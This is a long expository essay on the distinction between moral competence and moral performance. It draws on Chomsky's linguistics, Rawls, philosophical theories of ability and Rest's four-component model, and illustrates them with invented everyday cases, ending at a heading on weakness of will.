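# Moral competence and moral performance: why agents who can act well sometimes do not

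## What do "moral competence" and "moral performance" mean?

Moral competence is an agent's general ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Moral performance is what the agent does or says on particular occasions, judged morally. Performance does not match competence when someone who is able to act well fails to, or when someone without that ability happens to do the right thing. Philosophers and psychologists borrowed the terms from linguistics and use them in arguments about character, blame and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

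An invented case shows why the distinction is useful. A woman is walking to a meeting, already ten minutes late, when she sees a man slumped in a doorway with his chin on his chest. She keeps walking. She is a decent person by any ordinary standard. She visits a sick neighbour, and she returns the extra change when a cashier miscounts. If a friend had asked her that morning whether one should stop for a stranger who may be ill, she would have said yes without hesitation. That evening she remembers the man and is ashamed.

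Her performance that morning was poor, assuming the man might have needed help and nobody else was helping him. We can't tell from the story whether her competence was also poor. She may have had the ability and not used it, or she may never have had as much of it as her friends believe.

### Knowing a language and using it

The linguist Noam Chomsky gave the two words their technical sense in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Competence is a speaker's knowledge of her language, and performance is her actual use of it. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an idealised speaker who lives in a completely uniform speech community, knows its language perfectly, and never runs short of memory, loses concentration or makes mistakes in applying her knowledge. Real speakers abandon sentences halfway and break rules that they know. These lapses are common in ordinary talk,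 and nobody concludes from them that English speakers do not know English.

Chomsky gives the example of a sentence that begins "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out" and goes on to call this man a friend. Most readers lose the thread, yet the sentence breaks no rule of English. The students recognised a boy, the boy pointed out a man, and the man is the speaker's friend. The rule that forms a relative clause has applied twice, once inside the other. Readers get lost because they have to hold one clause in memory while starting and finishing another, and a finite memory can do that only so many times. Chomsky therefore distinguishes *grammatical* sentences, which the rules of the language generate, from *acceptable* ones, which people find natural and understand at once. Whether a sentence is grammatical is a matter of competence, while its acceptability is a matter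 of performance.

Chomsky tried to explain such failures as well as excuse them. A clause nested inside another clause of the same kind seems to be harder to follow than other sorts of nesting, which a finite memory alone would not predict. He suggested that the mind has a procedure for each kind of phrase and has trouble starting a procedure again before it has finished. If so, the pattern of errors is evidence about what limits people's use of the language they know.

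He also warned that speakers' reports about their own competence may be mistaken. They mostly cannot state the rules they have mastered. Nobody can observe competence directly, so linguists have to infer it from what people say and their intuitions about sentences.

### From grammar to morality

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), the political philosopher John Rawls extended the comparison to ethics, citing Chomsky's opening pages in a footnote. Rawls assumed that people past a certain age have a sense of justice, meaning a skill in judging things just or unjust and in giving reasons for those judgements. They can apply this skill to a potentially infinite number of cases. He thought that describing it would take principles well beyond the precepts people cite in everyday life, just as describing a native speaker's feel for grammar takes more than the rules she could recite.

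In Rawls's theory, "considered judgments" play the role that the ideal speaker plays in Chomsky's. These are the judgements in which people's moral capacities are most likely to show without distortion. Rawls sets aside judgements that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. The woman's answer at breakfast would count as a considered judgement, but whatever she told herself on the pavement would not, since it suited her to decide that the man was only asleep.

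In *Reviving Rawls' Linguistic Analogy*, Hauser, Young and Cushman (2006) turned Rawls's comparison between morality and language into a research programme for psychology. They propose that all humans have a moral faculty, which produces judgements based on the causes and consequences of actions. Much of the knowledge it uses is what they call operative, which people use without being able to explain it, rather than expressed, which they can put into words. A baseball fielder, for example, can run to where the ball will land without being able to write down the equation of its path. They explain performance with examples from language, where tiredness, a quarrel with a lover or a stadium full of listeners can affect how someone speaks. The philosopher and legal scholar John Mikhail developed the analogy at book length in *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011).

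Thomas Nagel objected that whatever native speakers agree on is English, whereas an act is not wrong just because ordinary people agree in condemning it. Mikhail replies that Nagel has overlooked Rawls's use of the competence–performance distinction. This reply partly works, because Rawls would discount a frightened crowd's verdict as performance. But a whole community could be calm, disinterested and still wrong. Rawls himself expects people to revise some of their judgements when they meet a persuasive account of justice, whereas English speakers do not revise their sense of what sounds right because a linguist has found a neater rule. Moral competence has a standard of correctness beyond the community's settled habits, and linguistic competence, as far as anyone can tell, does not.

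The more important strain in the analogy with grammar concerns action. Grammar is something people know, but acting morally also requires them to be moved by what they know. Rawls recognised this when he said that people ordinarily have "some desire" to act in line with their judgements of justice. In an earlier paper, *The Sense of Justice* (1963), he began from Rousseau's claim that this sense is not merely a product of the understanding but "a true sentiment of the heart enlightened by reason". Chomsky's account of competence has no counterpart to that desire and hardly needs one, because people seldom gain anything by breaking the rules of grammar, whereas they often gain by breaking moral rules.

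Suppose someone has a flawless moral faculty, in the sense of Hauser and colleagues. He judges every case correctly on paper, yet every morning for a year he steps over the man in the doorway. On a strictly linguistic model, he is fully competent but repeatedly performs badly. That is hard to accept, because after a year most people would say that something was missing from the ability itself.

The analogy may still be useful. Mallon, in *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy inside and out*, a commentary on that programme, grants that even a weak analogy could help a great deal in guiding experiments. The problem of inference carries over best. An observer sees only conduct, which ability and interference have produced together, and has to work out how much is due to each.

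### Two conceptions of moral competence

Writers on moral responsibility mean different things by "moral competence". Lubomira Radoilska (2023), in *Moral Competence and Mental Disorder*, finds two main conceptions. On the first, a morally competent agent *knows right from wrong*. She can reliably tell acceptable courses of action from objectionable ones in whatever circumstances she finds herself, whether or not she knows why they are acceptable. On the second, she *responds aptly to reasons*. She understands enough to weigh what speaks for and against an action, and to offer the justification, explanation or apology that she may owe to others. Radoilska describes the contrast as one of breadth against depth, and adds that the conceptions do not exclude each other.

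A new employee who has memorised the code of conduct may spot every violation without knowing what is bad about any of them. He does well on breadth, at least in the situations the code covers, but he will follow the code even when doing so would hurt somebody for no purpose.

Moral competence here means responsiveness to reasons, and moral knowledge (knowing right from wrong) is one part of it. *Psychopaths and Symmetry* (Talbert, 2021) uses nearly the same definition, on which an agent is morally competent if she can respond to moral considerations. "Respond" has to cover acting as well as judging. Radoilska's description emphasizes giving and weighing reasons. The woman in the example could do that well over breakfast, but it is in doubt whether she could then act on those reasons and stop.

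Moral competence also does not require the ability to explain one's reasons. The title of Cullity's *Stupid Goodness* comes from *Paradise Lost*, where Milton describes Satan as momentarily "stupidly good", responding admirably to reasons he cannot articulate. Cullity argues that this happens in real life too and matters morally, though it has limits. A man who always stops for people in trouble but cannot say why has moral competence in the sense used here.

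Radoilska suggests an addition to both conceptions, that moral competence may include habits of caring as well as skills. She infers this from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's observation that it would be absurd to say "I once knew the difference between right and wrong but have now forgotten it". People forget dates and let their Latin get rusty, but someone who no longer cares about right and wrong has become a different person, not just lost some knowledge or skill. Some version of Radoilska's suggestion must be right if competence includes acting, since a person whom moral reasons could never move would not be able to act on them. It is harder to say how much caring is needed, and whether it can lapse for a morning while the ability stays.

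The woman's shame in the evening is good evidence of what she could recognise then, but weaker evidence of what she could recognise earlier. One of Radoilska's examples comes from the memoir of Kay Redfield Jamison, a leading specialist in bipolar disorder who has the condition herself. After a manic episode, Jamison found a taxidermist's bill for a stuffed fox. She had loved animals all her life, and she was disgusted with herself. Radoilska treats her moral competence as compromised during the episode, even though her judgement was clear afterwards. Being late for a meeting is nothing like mania, and the natural reading is that the woman kept her ability all along. But that reading needs an account of what it is to keep an ability without using it, and of how what she can do in general relates to what she could do at that moment.

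It also assumes that the ability is hers alone, the way a speaker's grammar is in her head. The philosophers McGeer and Pettit, whose view Radoilska discusses, deny this. They hold that a person's capacity to respond to reasons depends partly on the audience around her, because other people's expectations make her more sensitive to the reasons that apply. If they are right, the woman might be less competent on a street where nobody expects anything of her, not just less prompted to use her competence. Radoilska cautions that some audiences are bad. Several of the memoirs she reads describe people who kept their sense of right and wrong by no longer listening to those around them. Her examples suggest that competence doesn't depend on an audience at every moment, though people may still acquire and maintain it with others' help.

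### Four combinations

An agent may have or lack moral competence and may perform well or badly, so there are four combinations. On a different morning the same woman stops, asks the man whether he can hear her and calls an ambulance, because he may be ill. She is competent and performs well. On the morning of the meeting she performs badly, though on the natural reading she is just as competent.

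The standard example of bad performance without competence is the psychopath. In the debate that Talbert takes up, psychopaths act deliberately and on judgements about reasons, much as responsible agents do, but lack the capacity to respond to moral considerations. A psychopath of this kind notices the figure in the doorway, checks that nobody is watching and steals the figure's wallet. This description is a philosophical type, and how closely people with the diagnosis fit it is a question for psychiatry.

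Good performance without competence is the hardest combination to spot. It can happen by luck, as when a three-year-old gives the man her sandwich because she is tired of carrying it. It can also happen by imitation, as when a passer-by stops only because the person ahead of him did. Cunningham, in *Moral Worth & Knowing How to Respond to Reasons*, describes two people who do the right thing but deserve no moral credit for it: a shopper who avoids retailers that rely on sweatshops merely to fit in with his ethically conscious friends, and someone who keeps a promise merely for fear of a bad reputation.

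Cunningham's point is about credit, however, and a lack of credit does not prove a lack of competence. Even a fully competent person may sometimes keep a promise for a bad motive. The shopper lacks competence only if he can respond to his friends' approval but not to the workers' conditions, so that he would go back to buying sweatshop goods if his friends did.

### Two mistaken inferences

Because all four combinations occur, a single occasion is weak evidence of whether someone is competent. One error is to infer incompetence from a single failure, for example by concluding that because she walked past, she cannot see what matters or cannot act on it. This is like deciding that someone doesn't know English because they garbled one sentence. The opposite error is to infer competence from a single success. A tourist can read a perfect sentence from a phrasebook and not understand the reply.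 Anyone testing a language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text) risks making the same error when the model gives one good moral answer.

How people act when circumstances change is better evidence. If the woman stops on days when she has time, and the shopper keeps up his boycott after his friends have dropped theirs, it is more plausible that each is responding to the moral reason. If the shopper's conduct changes whenever the fashion does, his good record is only weak evidence that he is responding to that reason.

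Attributing every failure to performance is also risky, because we can then call anyone competent, whatever they do. Chomsky's appeal to memory avoided this problem because it led to testable predictions. Listeners should quickly lose track of nested clauses, but a sentence that only adds clauses at the end, like the one about the cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese, should not overload memory however long it gets.

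In *The Relevance of a Competence/Performance Distinction to Theory Selection in Ethics* (1986), Michael Stingl proposes a similar test for moral intuitions. He describes moral competence as a general capacity for impartial judgement. When an intuition falls short of the aim this capacity would give us, he asks whether the capacity could have produced it by combining badly with other factors. The same test applies to conduct. Hurry explains why the woman walked past only if hurry keeps people like her from stopping and she stops when she has time.

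## What is it to have an ability that one does not use?

Most people would say that the woman who walked past the man in the doorway could have stopped. They credit her with an ability that she was not using. People often say similar things about others, for example that a sleeping pianist can play the piano or that a cyclist sitting on a train can ride a bicycle, but philosophers have found it hard to explain what it is to have such an ability.

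Aristotle argues in the *Metaphysics* that having an ability is different from exercising it. According to him, the Megarians, a rival school, denied this and held that a man is able to build only while he is building. Aristotle found the consequences absurd. A builder would lose his craft whenever he stopped work and regain it without a lesson when he resumed, and people would go blind whenever they shut their eyes. People even have abilities that they never exercise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a speaker who can utter a meaningful sentence that she never utters.

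If the Megarians were right, moral competence could never differ from moral performance, and everyone who failed to help would have been unable to help. If we reject their view, we still have to explain what makes it true that someone can do a thing she isn't doing. Most of the answers come from philosophers writing about free will, who use examples such as golf, darts and piano playing, and these answers help explain moral ability up to a point.

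### General and specific ability

The philosopher Alfred Mele remarks that he is able to golf, though he has not golfed for years, and that he is not able to golf just now, because he is in his office, which is too small for a golf course. Kittle (2022) points out in *On General and Non-General Abilities* that these statements must be compatible, or we could not distinguish Mele from someone who has never learned the game. Mele has the *general ability* to golf because he can do it across a wide range of circumstances. In his office he lacks the *specific ability*, which requires the means and opportunity to golf here and now. He could regain it with a short drive to a golf course, whereas a beginner would need months of practice.

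Something about the person himself may also stop him from acting at a particular moment. Kittle, in *Abilities to do otherwise*, explains a distinction of the philosopher Kadri Vihvelin's with two equally good cyclists, Selene and Tom. Selene is sober, and Tom has just finished a bottle of vodka and can hardly stand. Tom still has the skill, and he may have his bicycle beside him, but there is a clear sense in which Selene can ride at that moment and he cannot. Hurry resembles Mele's office in that the time of the meeting is part of the woman's circumstances, but it also resembles Tom's drunkenness in that feeling rushed is a fact about her.

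General abilities also vary in the range of circumstances they cover. Kittle imagines Marvin, who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while one particular song is playing, and Margot, who can do it to any music. Neither can do it in silence, where both lack the opportunity but keep their general ability. Margot's ability is still much wider than Marvin's. When people ask whether someone can do something, they usually have some range of circumstances in mind. In another of Kittle's examples, Ann asks her brother whether their frail father can walk, and she means the fifty flat metres between his door and the car. The answer may be yes even if he could not walk up a hill.

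The woman might therefore have the general ability to stop for strangers who may be ill, or only the narrower ability to stop for them when she has time.

### The conditional analysis

A natural way to explain an unused ability is to say what would happen if the agent tried to use it. A swimmer in an armchair can swim because, if she got into the water and tried, she would swim. David Hume wrote something close to this in the eighteenth century, and G. E. Moore gave it its best-known form in 1912, hoping to show that people could have acted otherwise even if earlier events had determined what they did. Philosophers call it the *conditional analysis*:

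S can do A if and only if S would do A if S tried (or chose) to do A.

It gives the right answer in many cases, which is partly why it has lasted, but it fails in two kinds of case.

The philosopher J. L. Austin wrote about a golfer who misses a short putt. Suppose the golfer is good and the putt is easy. He tried to hole it and failed, so it is false that he would have holed it if he had tried. According to the analysis, then, he could not hole it. But good golfers can hole easy putts, and they occasionally miss them. A defender may answer that the analysis is about specific ability only, and that on this occasion the golfer lacked the specific ability while keeping the general one. Vetter and Jaster (2017) show a problem with this answer in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*. If you try to pick up a coin and it slips from your fingers, the defender has to say that you were unable to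 pick it up, and must say the same of every failed attempt.

Keith Lehrer's example raises the opposite problem, in which the analysis credits a man with an ability he lacks. Someone offers him a bowl of sweets that includes small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and he cannot bring himself to choose one. But if he had chosen one, he would have taken it. In the situation most like the real one in which he chooses a red sweet, the aversion is gone, so nothing prevents him from taking it. He therefore passes the test in the analysis, although in fact he cannot touch the red sweets. A patient in a coma also passes, because she would try to raise her arm only if she were awake, and then she would succeed.

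Christopher Peacocke proposed a repair that adds a further condition, that the agent's trying must be a "close" possibility, meaning roughly that nobody could safely rely on her not trying. This excludes a lifelong phobia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a man whose aversion is a mood that comes and goes unpredictably. The mood might lift at any moment, so his choosing a red sweet is a close possibility, yet while the mood lasts he is as unable to take one as Lehrer's man. Similarly, the woman's hurry would be over by lunchtime, but that alone does not prove that she could have stopped while it lasted.

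### Masks, finks and dispositions

Philosophers who study material objects had met the same difficulties with fragility. A glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile even though it would not break if something struck it, so calling a glass fragile cannot just mean that it would break if struck. The packing *masks* the glass's fragility, because it stops the disposition from showing without removing it.

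A disposition can also disappear just as it is about to show. A live electric wire is disposed to conduct current when someone touches it, but a safety device that cuts the power at the first touch would remove that disposition. Such a device is called a *fink*. Human abilities can have both masks and finks. A cramp masks a swimmer's ability to swim. Someone who knows how to dress a wound, but who panics and forgets everything at the sight of blood, has the ability until it is needed.

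Michael Fara, Vihvelin and others suggested that the conditional analysis may fail for abilities because abilities are dispositions of a certain kind, and such analyses fail for dispositions in general. On Fara's version, a person has the ability to do something in certain circumstances if and only if she is disposed to do it when she tries to do it in those circumstances. This explains how the golfer can miss the putt and still have the ability to make it. A gust of wind that carries the ball off line masks his ability, as the styrofoam masks the fragility of the glass.

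Lehrer's man is harder to accommodate because he seems to have the disposition too. Fara answers that nothing can be disposed to respond to a condition it cannot be in. On his view, a rubber ball nailed to a wall has no disposition to bounce when dropped, because nobody can drop it. Likewise, a man who cannot try to take a red sweet has no disposition to take one when he tries. Randolph Clarke objected that a ball's bounciness should not depend on whether it has a nail through it. Vetter and Jaster agree, and the objection seems clearly right, since the nail does not change the rubber.

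Vihvelin's answer, which is more interesting for ethics, is that an ability may be a bundle of dispositions. Lehrer's man might be disposed to take a sweet if he tries, yet lack another part of the bundle, the ability to choose for reasons. That ability includes dispositions to deliberate and to form intentions based on what one wants and believes. Vetter and Jaster reply that the same problem arises for the bundle. A coma might leave all of these dispositions intact but deprive them of input, so that no desire or belief arises to trigger them. They conclude that abilities differ from dispositions, because a wire can keep its disposition even if nothing ever touches it, whereas an able agent, at least in one important sense of "able", has to be in a position to start the action herself.

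Barbara Vetter's *Are Abilities Dispositions?* raises the further objection that people exercise abilities without trying or intending to do what they do. Vetter scratches her nose while thinking about a sentence. A cyclist on a wet road makes small corrections to stay upright, with no time to decide on any of them. If an ability were a disposition to do something when one tries, these would not count as exercises of ability. A supporter of the theory can reply that it correctly identifies who *has* an ability, even if it misdescribes some of the occasions on which people use it. Vetter answers that some abilities are only exercised without trying, such as the ability to play absent-mindedly with one's jewellery. That example is slight, but some moral actions are like the cyclist's corrections. A man who catches a stranger's elbow on the stairs has usually done it before he has intended anything.

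Clarke raises a broader objection, which the 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses. If something would stop me from acting, and neither the obstacle nor its effect is up to me, then I may have a general capacity to act and still be unable to act in an ordinary sense. A defender of the dispositional theory can again reply that it is a theory of general ability. Such a theory may be reasonable, but it does not cover whether the woman could have stopped that morning.

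### Ability as a rate of success

Jaster (2020), in *Agents’ Abilities*, starts from the idea that ability has to do with succeeding often enough. In its simple version, her *success view* is that an agent has the ability to do something if and only if she does it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do it. The measure is a fraction, which she calls the modal success rate:

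modal success rate = (relevant situations in which the agent intends to do A and does it) ÷ (relevant situations in which she intends to do A)

The rate of success is measured across possible situations, most of which will never happen, so an agent's record of actual attempts is only evidence of that rate. Someone who has tried to play a sonata twice, both times with a fever, has a bad record but may be able to play it very well.

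Two things are deliberately left open: which situations are relevant and how high a success rate is high enough. Both depend on what the speaker wants to know. Suppose that Omar has learned on a first-aid course to turn an unconscious person safely onto their side. Of a hundred possible situations in which he intends to do it, sixty are on a level floor with plenty of space and forty are in awkward places such as staircases. (The numbers are invented, and nobody could actually count such situations.) He succeeds in 57 of the sixty and 12 of the forty.

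| Relevant situations | Successes | Rate | Enough for a village fête (60%)? | Enough for an ambulance crew (90%)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69 of 100 | 69% | Yes | No |
| Level floor only | 57 of 60 | 95% | Yes | Yes |
| Awkward places only | 12 of 40 | 30% | No | No |

Omar is the same in every row. The fête organiser and the ambulance service are asking different questions about him, and both can get a true answer.

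Jaster also allows for someone who manages an act reliably but badly. She suggests what she calls a toy model, which adds a score for reliability and a score for achievement, each weighted by how much it matters. If each of Omar's successes earns 0.6 out of 1 for quality and each failure earns nothing, his average achievement over the hundred cases is about 0.41. With equal weights of one half, his overall score is about 0.55, and he no longer reaches the standard for the fête.

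One missed putt hardly alters the golfer's proportion of successes, so he keeps his general ability. A lucky hit does not confer an ability either. Anthony Kenny's hopeless darts player, who hits the bull once in a lifetime, has a very low success rate. Kikkert, in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, separates two things that an able agent has and such a player lacks. The able agent has control over the particular throw, which makes the difference between skill and luck, and has the act available in a variety of circumstances.

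Specific abilities come from holding more of the actual situation fixed. If we hold everything fixed, including the agent's state of mind, we get what Jaster calls a *particular ability*. She assumes determinism here, so only the actual situation is relevant, and people are able to do exactly what they intend and succeed in doing. This is close to what the Megarians thought. More often, Jaster argues, we hold fixed everything except the agent's motives, which gives us what she calls a *conative ability*. Someone with a firecracker in one hand and a lighter in the other, who is too anxious to light it, has the conative ability to light it but not the particular one. Jaster thinks we usually mean a conative ability when we say that a person could have done otherwise. Her examples include a moral person who could have stolen a wallet but wasn't motivated to.

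### When the failure lies in the intention

Omar tries to turn the patient and sometimes fails, and the golfer tries to hole the putt. In most moral failures, the person does not try. The woman walked on without attempting to help the man. If ability is success *given* the intention, then cases where someone fails to form the intention are not counted when we assess the ability.

Suppose there are 200 possible situations in which the woman passes someone who may be ill and has no other help. She has time in 120 of them and is late in 80. When she has time, she intends to get help in 100 situations and succeeds in 90. When she is late, she intends to get help in only 10 and succeeds in 9. Her modal success rate is 90 per cent in both cases, so by this measure hurry makes no difference to her ability. Yet she gets help for the person in 75 per cent of the situations when she has time and in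 about 11 per cent when she is late.

Jaster's view requires that the agent intend the act in at least one relevant situation. The patient in the coma fails this requirement, and so does a brainwashed cult member who cannot form the intention to leave. Neither has any such situations, so the denominator of each one's fraction is zero. But Jaster describes this requirement as minimal, and for moral purposes it is very weak. A man who would intend to help in ten situations out of ten thousand, and would succeed in all ten, easily meets it.

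Conative ability is not enough for moral competence. A psychopath who steals a man's wallet has the conative ability to leave it alone, because he would leave it alone if he wanted to. This matters, but it does not show that he can respond to the fact that the wallet belongs to somebody else. Moral competence includes being moved by such facts, so it must also include an ability to form the right intention.

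The same formula does not explain the ability to intend to help. It would imply that the woman can intend to help if she forms that intention often enough when she *intends* to form it. But people seldom intend to intend things, and we could also ask whether she was able to form the further intention. Jaster notices a regress of this kind in theories that explain ability by what happens when an agent tries, if trying is itself an action. This is one of her reasons for building her theory on intentions, which are not actions.

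Her book offers a better model in its account of abilities that do not involve acting. People can digest food, hear sounds, and read street signs without meaning to. Such abilities depend on how often the right response follows a suitable trigger, such as swallowing the food or facing the sign. We can treat forming an intention in the same way. The trigger is a moral reason the agent encounters, such as the sight of someone who may be ill, and the agent succeeds if she forms the intention to help when she ought to. This requires no earlier intention, so there is no regress. Measuring this ability does require a moral judgment about when she ought to help.

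The woman forms the right intention in 100 of the 120 unhurried situations (83 per cent) and in 10 of the 80 hurried ones (12.5 per cent).

This measure is also flawed, because it counts every refusal as evidence of inability. Imagine a man who notices when people need help and knows that he should give it, but nearly always prefers to go home to dinner. His rate is close to zero, so the measure classes him as unable to intend to help, just as Lehrer's man is unable to choose a red sweet. Most of us would say that he can but won't. A theory on which nobody can have this ability and habitually not use it partly returns to the Megarian view.

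We can often tell "won't" from "can't" by asking what would happen if the reason were stronger or harder to miss. Lehrer's man would not take a red sweet even if he had an excellent reason to. If the man on his way to dinner would turn back for a child screaming in the road, he can respond to other people's need, though it has to be disgracefully great before he does. The reason we vary has to be a moral one, because if he turned back for fifty pounds, that would show only that he responds to money. If no degree of need in anyone else would move him, it is hard to maintain that he has the ability and merely declines to use it. The man who steps over the same person in the same doorway every morning for a year may be someone whom no degree of need would move.

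Some philosophers would not accept that having an ability is just a matter of fitting a pattern of this sort. Helen Steward holds that agents have two-way powers, which they can exercise or not at a given moment even with everything that led up to that moment held fixed. If she is right, the man on his way to dinner has a power to turn back that we could not capture by counting situations. But we would still want to know whether he had that power on a particular evening, and our best evidence seems to be how he responds when the reasons change.

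### What hurry did to the woman

On any of these theories, she still had her general ability that morning, provided that she had it to begin with, because being late for one meeting is not a lasting feature of a person. The case would be different if she were late for something every day of her life. Jaster notes that when we ask whether a singer with permanent stage fright can sing on stage, we may hold the stage fright fixed, and then the answer may be no.

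Whether she kept her specific ability depends on what we mean by it. If we hold every fact fixed, including her state of mind, she could not have stopped, but in this sense nobody could ever have done anything they did not do, whether or not they were in a hurry. If we hold fixed everything except her motives, she could have stopped, since she could walk and speak and the doorway was beside her. Hurry would have removed her ability in a more serious sense only if it had gripped her as the aversion grips Lehrer's man, so that she would have walked on even if the man she passed had called out to her. An ordinary person who is ten minutes late for a meeting is not in that state.

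Hurry may have masked her ability to form the intention. On this account, the sight of a man with his chin on his chest would normally have been enough to make her stop, but hurry prevented that response, as the packing keeps the glass from breaking. This differs from what the wind did to the golfer, because she never tried. Nor was hurry a fink, since she was already in a hurry before she saw him.

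Perhaps the woman's ability to help never extended to mornings when she is late, just as Marvin's ability to memorise cards never extended to silent rooms. When he fails in silence, we would not naturally say that silence masks his ability. We would expect the woman to behave the same way on the next late morning whether her ability is masked or absent, so her behaviour may not show which description is right. For a card trick, it hardly matters which range of circumstances we choose. It matters more for helping, because people fall ill on busy mornings as well as free ones, and helping usually requires the helper to give something up. An ability to help only when there is nothing else to do is a real ability, but it isn't much of a moral one. If the woman fails to help on nearly every late morning, it is too generous to call her ability "masked".

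Hurry may also have neither masked nor removed her ability, but only given her a competing reason, which is not an obstacle to using it. She may have seen that the man might need her, felt moved to help, and gone to her meeting anyway, in which case she had the ability and did not use it. Philosophers call this weakness of will if she also judged that stopping was better. The details of the story slightly support this reading. She looked at him long enough to notice how his head was hanging, and she would hardly have needed to decide that he was only asleep if it had not occurred to her that he might be ill.

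## What has to go right between seeing what is right and doing it?

The woman on her way to the meeting may have been in too much of a hurry to feel she ought to help the man in the doorway, or she may have felt she ought to help but put her meeting first. These failures occur at different points, and the psychologist James Rest's four components of moral conduct help to locate them. Someone has to notice that a moral matter is at stake, judge what to do, give that judgement priority over other aims, and carry it out.

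### Four places to fail

Rest called the components sensitivity, judgement, motivation and character. By "character" he meant the persistence and skill needed to see an action through, not lasting traits such as compassion, so "implementation" is a clearer name. Bebeau (2008) uses that name in *Promoting Ethical Development and Professionalism* and points out that a professional fully committed to her profession's values may still miss a moral problem or fail to act on it effectively. Other people see only what she did, and may call her unethical whichever component failed.

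A failure to notice can be as ordinary as a man reading his phone on a full train while a woman on crutches stands beside him. He would gladly give her his seat, but he hasn't looked up. Sensitivity also includes working out who might be affected, what one could do for them and how they would feel about it. Noise, routine, an absorbing task or the calm of other passengers can interfere with this sensitivity. One such lapse is weak evidence against his competence, especially if he gets up as soon as someone nudges him. But if he needs a nudge every morning, he lacks part of the ability, because moral competence includes recognising moral reasons without constant help.

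The next failure is one of judgement. A daughter has noticed that her father's driving is getting worse. She could speak to him or to his doctor, but after a phone call in which he sounds like his old self, she decides to say nothing. She is tired and has heard only his side. If she would change her mind after a night's sleep and a talk with the neighbour whose gatepost he hit, she can judge such matters well but judged this one badly. Her competence is in doubt if nothing she learned would change her mind.

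The nature of a moral issue can also make it easier or harder to handle. As *Putting the Pieces Back Together* explains, Thomas Jones argued in 1991 that ethical decisions depend on the issue's "moral intensity", which includes how serious the harm is and how close the victim is to the person deciding. For example, someone who would never take twenty pounds from a neighbour may overstate an insurance claim by two hundred without much thought.

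People can also judge correctly and then put something else first. Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. The morning is hot, so he sends a message saying he is ill and goes to the beach, knowing that he shouldn't. The heat tempted him, but he could still have kept his promise. His competence comes into question only if he would let his friends down for almost anything, however badly they needed him.

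Finally, someone may have the right priorities and still fail to carry out the action. An employee goes to her manager's office to report that a colleague is being bullied. The manager frowns at her first sentence, and the employee changes the subject to the holiday rota. She noticed the problem, judged it correctly and cared enough to go to the manager. Fear may have kept her from using her ability to speak up, or she may never have learned to raise an unwelcome subject with someone more powerful. In the second case she lacks a skill, and practice would help her more than further instruction about bullying.

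If all four components were one ability, people who did well on one would tend to do well on the others. *The independence of James Rest's components of morality* (2013) tested this with records from 385 dental students, whose course had measured each component separately. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.34, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Even at 0.34, scores on one measure account for only about 12 per cent of the variation in the other. The true correlations may be somewhat higher, because unreliable scores and a narrow range of people both tend to lower them. The original raters of sensitivity had disagreed too much, so the researchers had 120 portfolios scored again, and dental students probably differ from one another less than people in general do. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that someone with good moral judgement will notice problems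 or act on them.

### How closely conduct follows judgement

Psychologists have mostly studied the link between judgement and conduct. Many used the scheme of Lawrence Kohlberg, who asked people about moral dilemmas and sorted their reasoning into six stages. People reason about punishment and their own advantage at the lowest stages, and about principles of justice at the highest.

Augusto Blasi (1980), in *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action*, reviewed studies that compared moral reasoning with delinquency, honesty, altruism, conformity and other conduct. He concluded that the studies overall seemed to support a link between moral reasoning and conduct, but that this support needed qualifying in each area. On delinquency, ten of the fifteen studies he selected found that delinquents reasoned at a lower stage. *Embracing the Complexity of Moral Action* describes the correlations he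 catalogued as consistently small. Kupfersmid and Wonderly (1980) more bluntly subtitled their paper *Moral maturity and behavior* "Failure to find a link".

Later evidence on delinquency is clearer. Across fifty studies, young offenders scored 0.76 standard deviations lower in moral reasoning than others their age, and the association remained after controls for age, gender, intelligence and social class. The gap is substantial, but the groups overlap a great deal. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a randomly chosen delinquent would outscore a randomly chosen non-delinquent about three times in ten. The gap was also larger for offenders in custody and in studies where scorers knew who the offenders were, so imprisonment or biased scoring may explain part of it.

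Rest's model predicts only a modest link between reasoning and action, since a high score for reasoning covers just one of the four components. Blasi thought the main missing factor was *moral identity*, the extent to which people see being moral as part of who they are. On his account, someone who acts badly betrays not only a principle, as Kohlberg held, but also herself, and that should matter more to her.

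Studies of unusually good people partly support him. *Embracing the Complexity of Moral Action* describes three-to-five-hour interviews with 24 computer scientists and engineers whose conduct was exemplary. None of them mentioned using their profession's codes of ethics, although some had written those codes. They spent little time deciding what was right and a great deal working out how to achieve it. Other research suggests that for some exemplary people, moral goals have become part of their sense of self. But researchers chose these people because they had acted well, and years of acting well may have shaped how they see themselves.

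Moral identity may be a weak motive for most people, and the wish to be a good person can turn into a wish to look like one. Jeremy Frimer and colleagues found that people described more moral goals when they saw themselves as others might see them than as the one who has to act. In research on moral licensing, people were sometimes less willing to do good just after their good opinion of themselves had been confirmed.

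### When the judgement itself gives way

The psychologist Albert Bandura described another way a person's moral standards may fail to guide her, which he called *moral disengagement*. People usually follow their standards partly because they expect to reproach themselves if they don't. Bandura argued that they can avoid this reproach without giving up their standards, by redescribing what they are doing so that the standards no longer seem to apply.

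An employee adds forty pounds to an expenses claim and calls it rounding up. He tells himself that the firm underpays him, that the directors fly first class, that everyone in the department does it and that nobody will miss the money. By the time he signs the form, he no longer thinks he is stealing. Bandura had names for all of these rationalisations, including *euphemistic labelling* for calling it rounding up, *advantageous comparison* for pointing to the directors and *diffusion of responsibility* for saying that everyone does it.

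The man who went to the beach still believed that he should keep his promise, but the employee has changed his judgement, so he has nothing to override and may feel no guilt. In Rest's terms, a problem with his priorities has distorted his judgement and even what he notices. The woman may have done something similar if wanting to keep walking led her to decide that the man in the doorway was only asleep.

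We can sometimes detect disengagement by asking the person about somebody else. If the employee would call it theft when a colleague he dislikes adds forty pounds, this suggests that he still has the standard and can apply it, at least when he has nothing to gain. But a bookkeeper who can add up every column except those involving his own money is not competent. Similarly, if the employee's judgement is biased whenever his own interests are at stake, he is less competent than his opinions of other people suggest.

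### Weakness of will and compulsion

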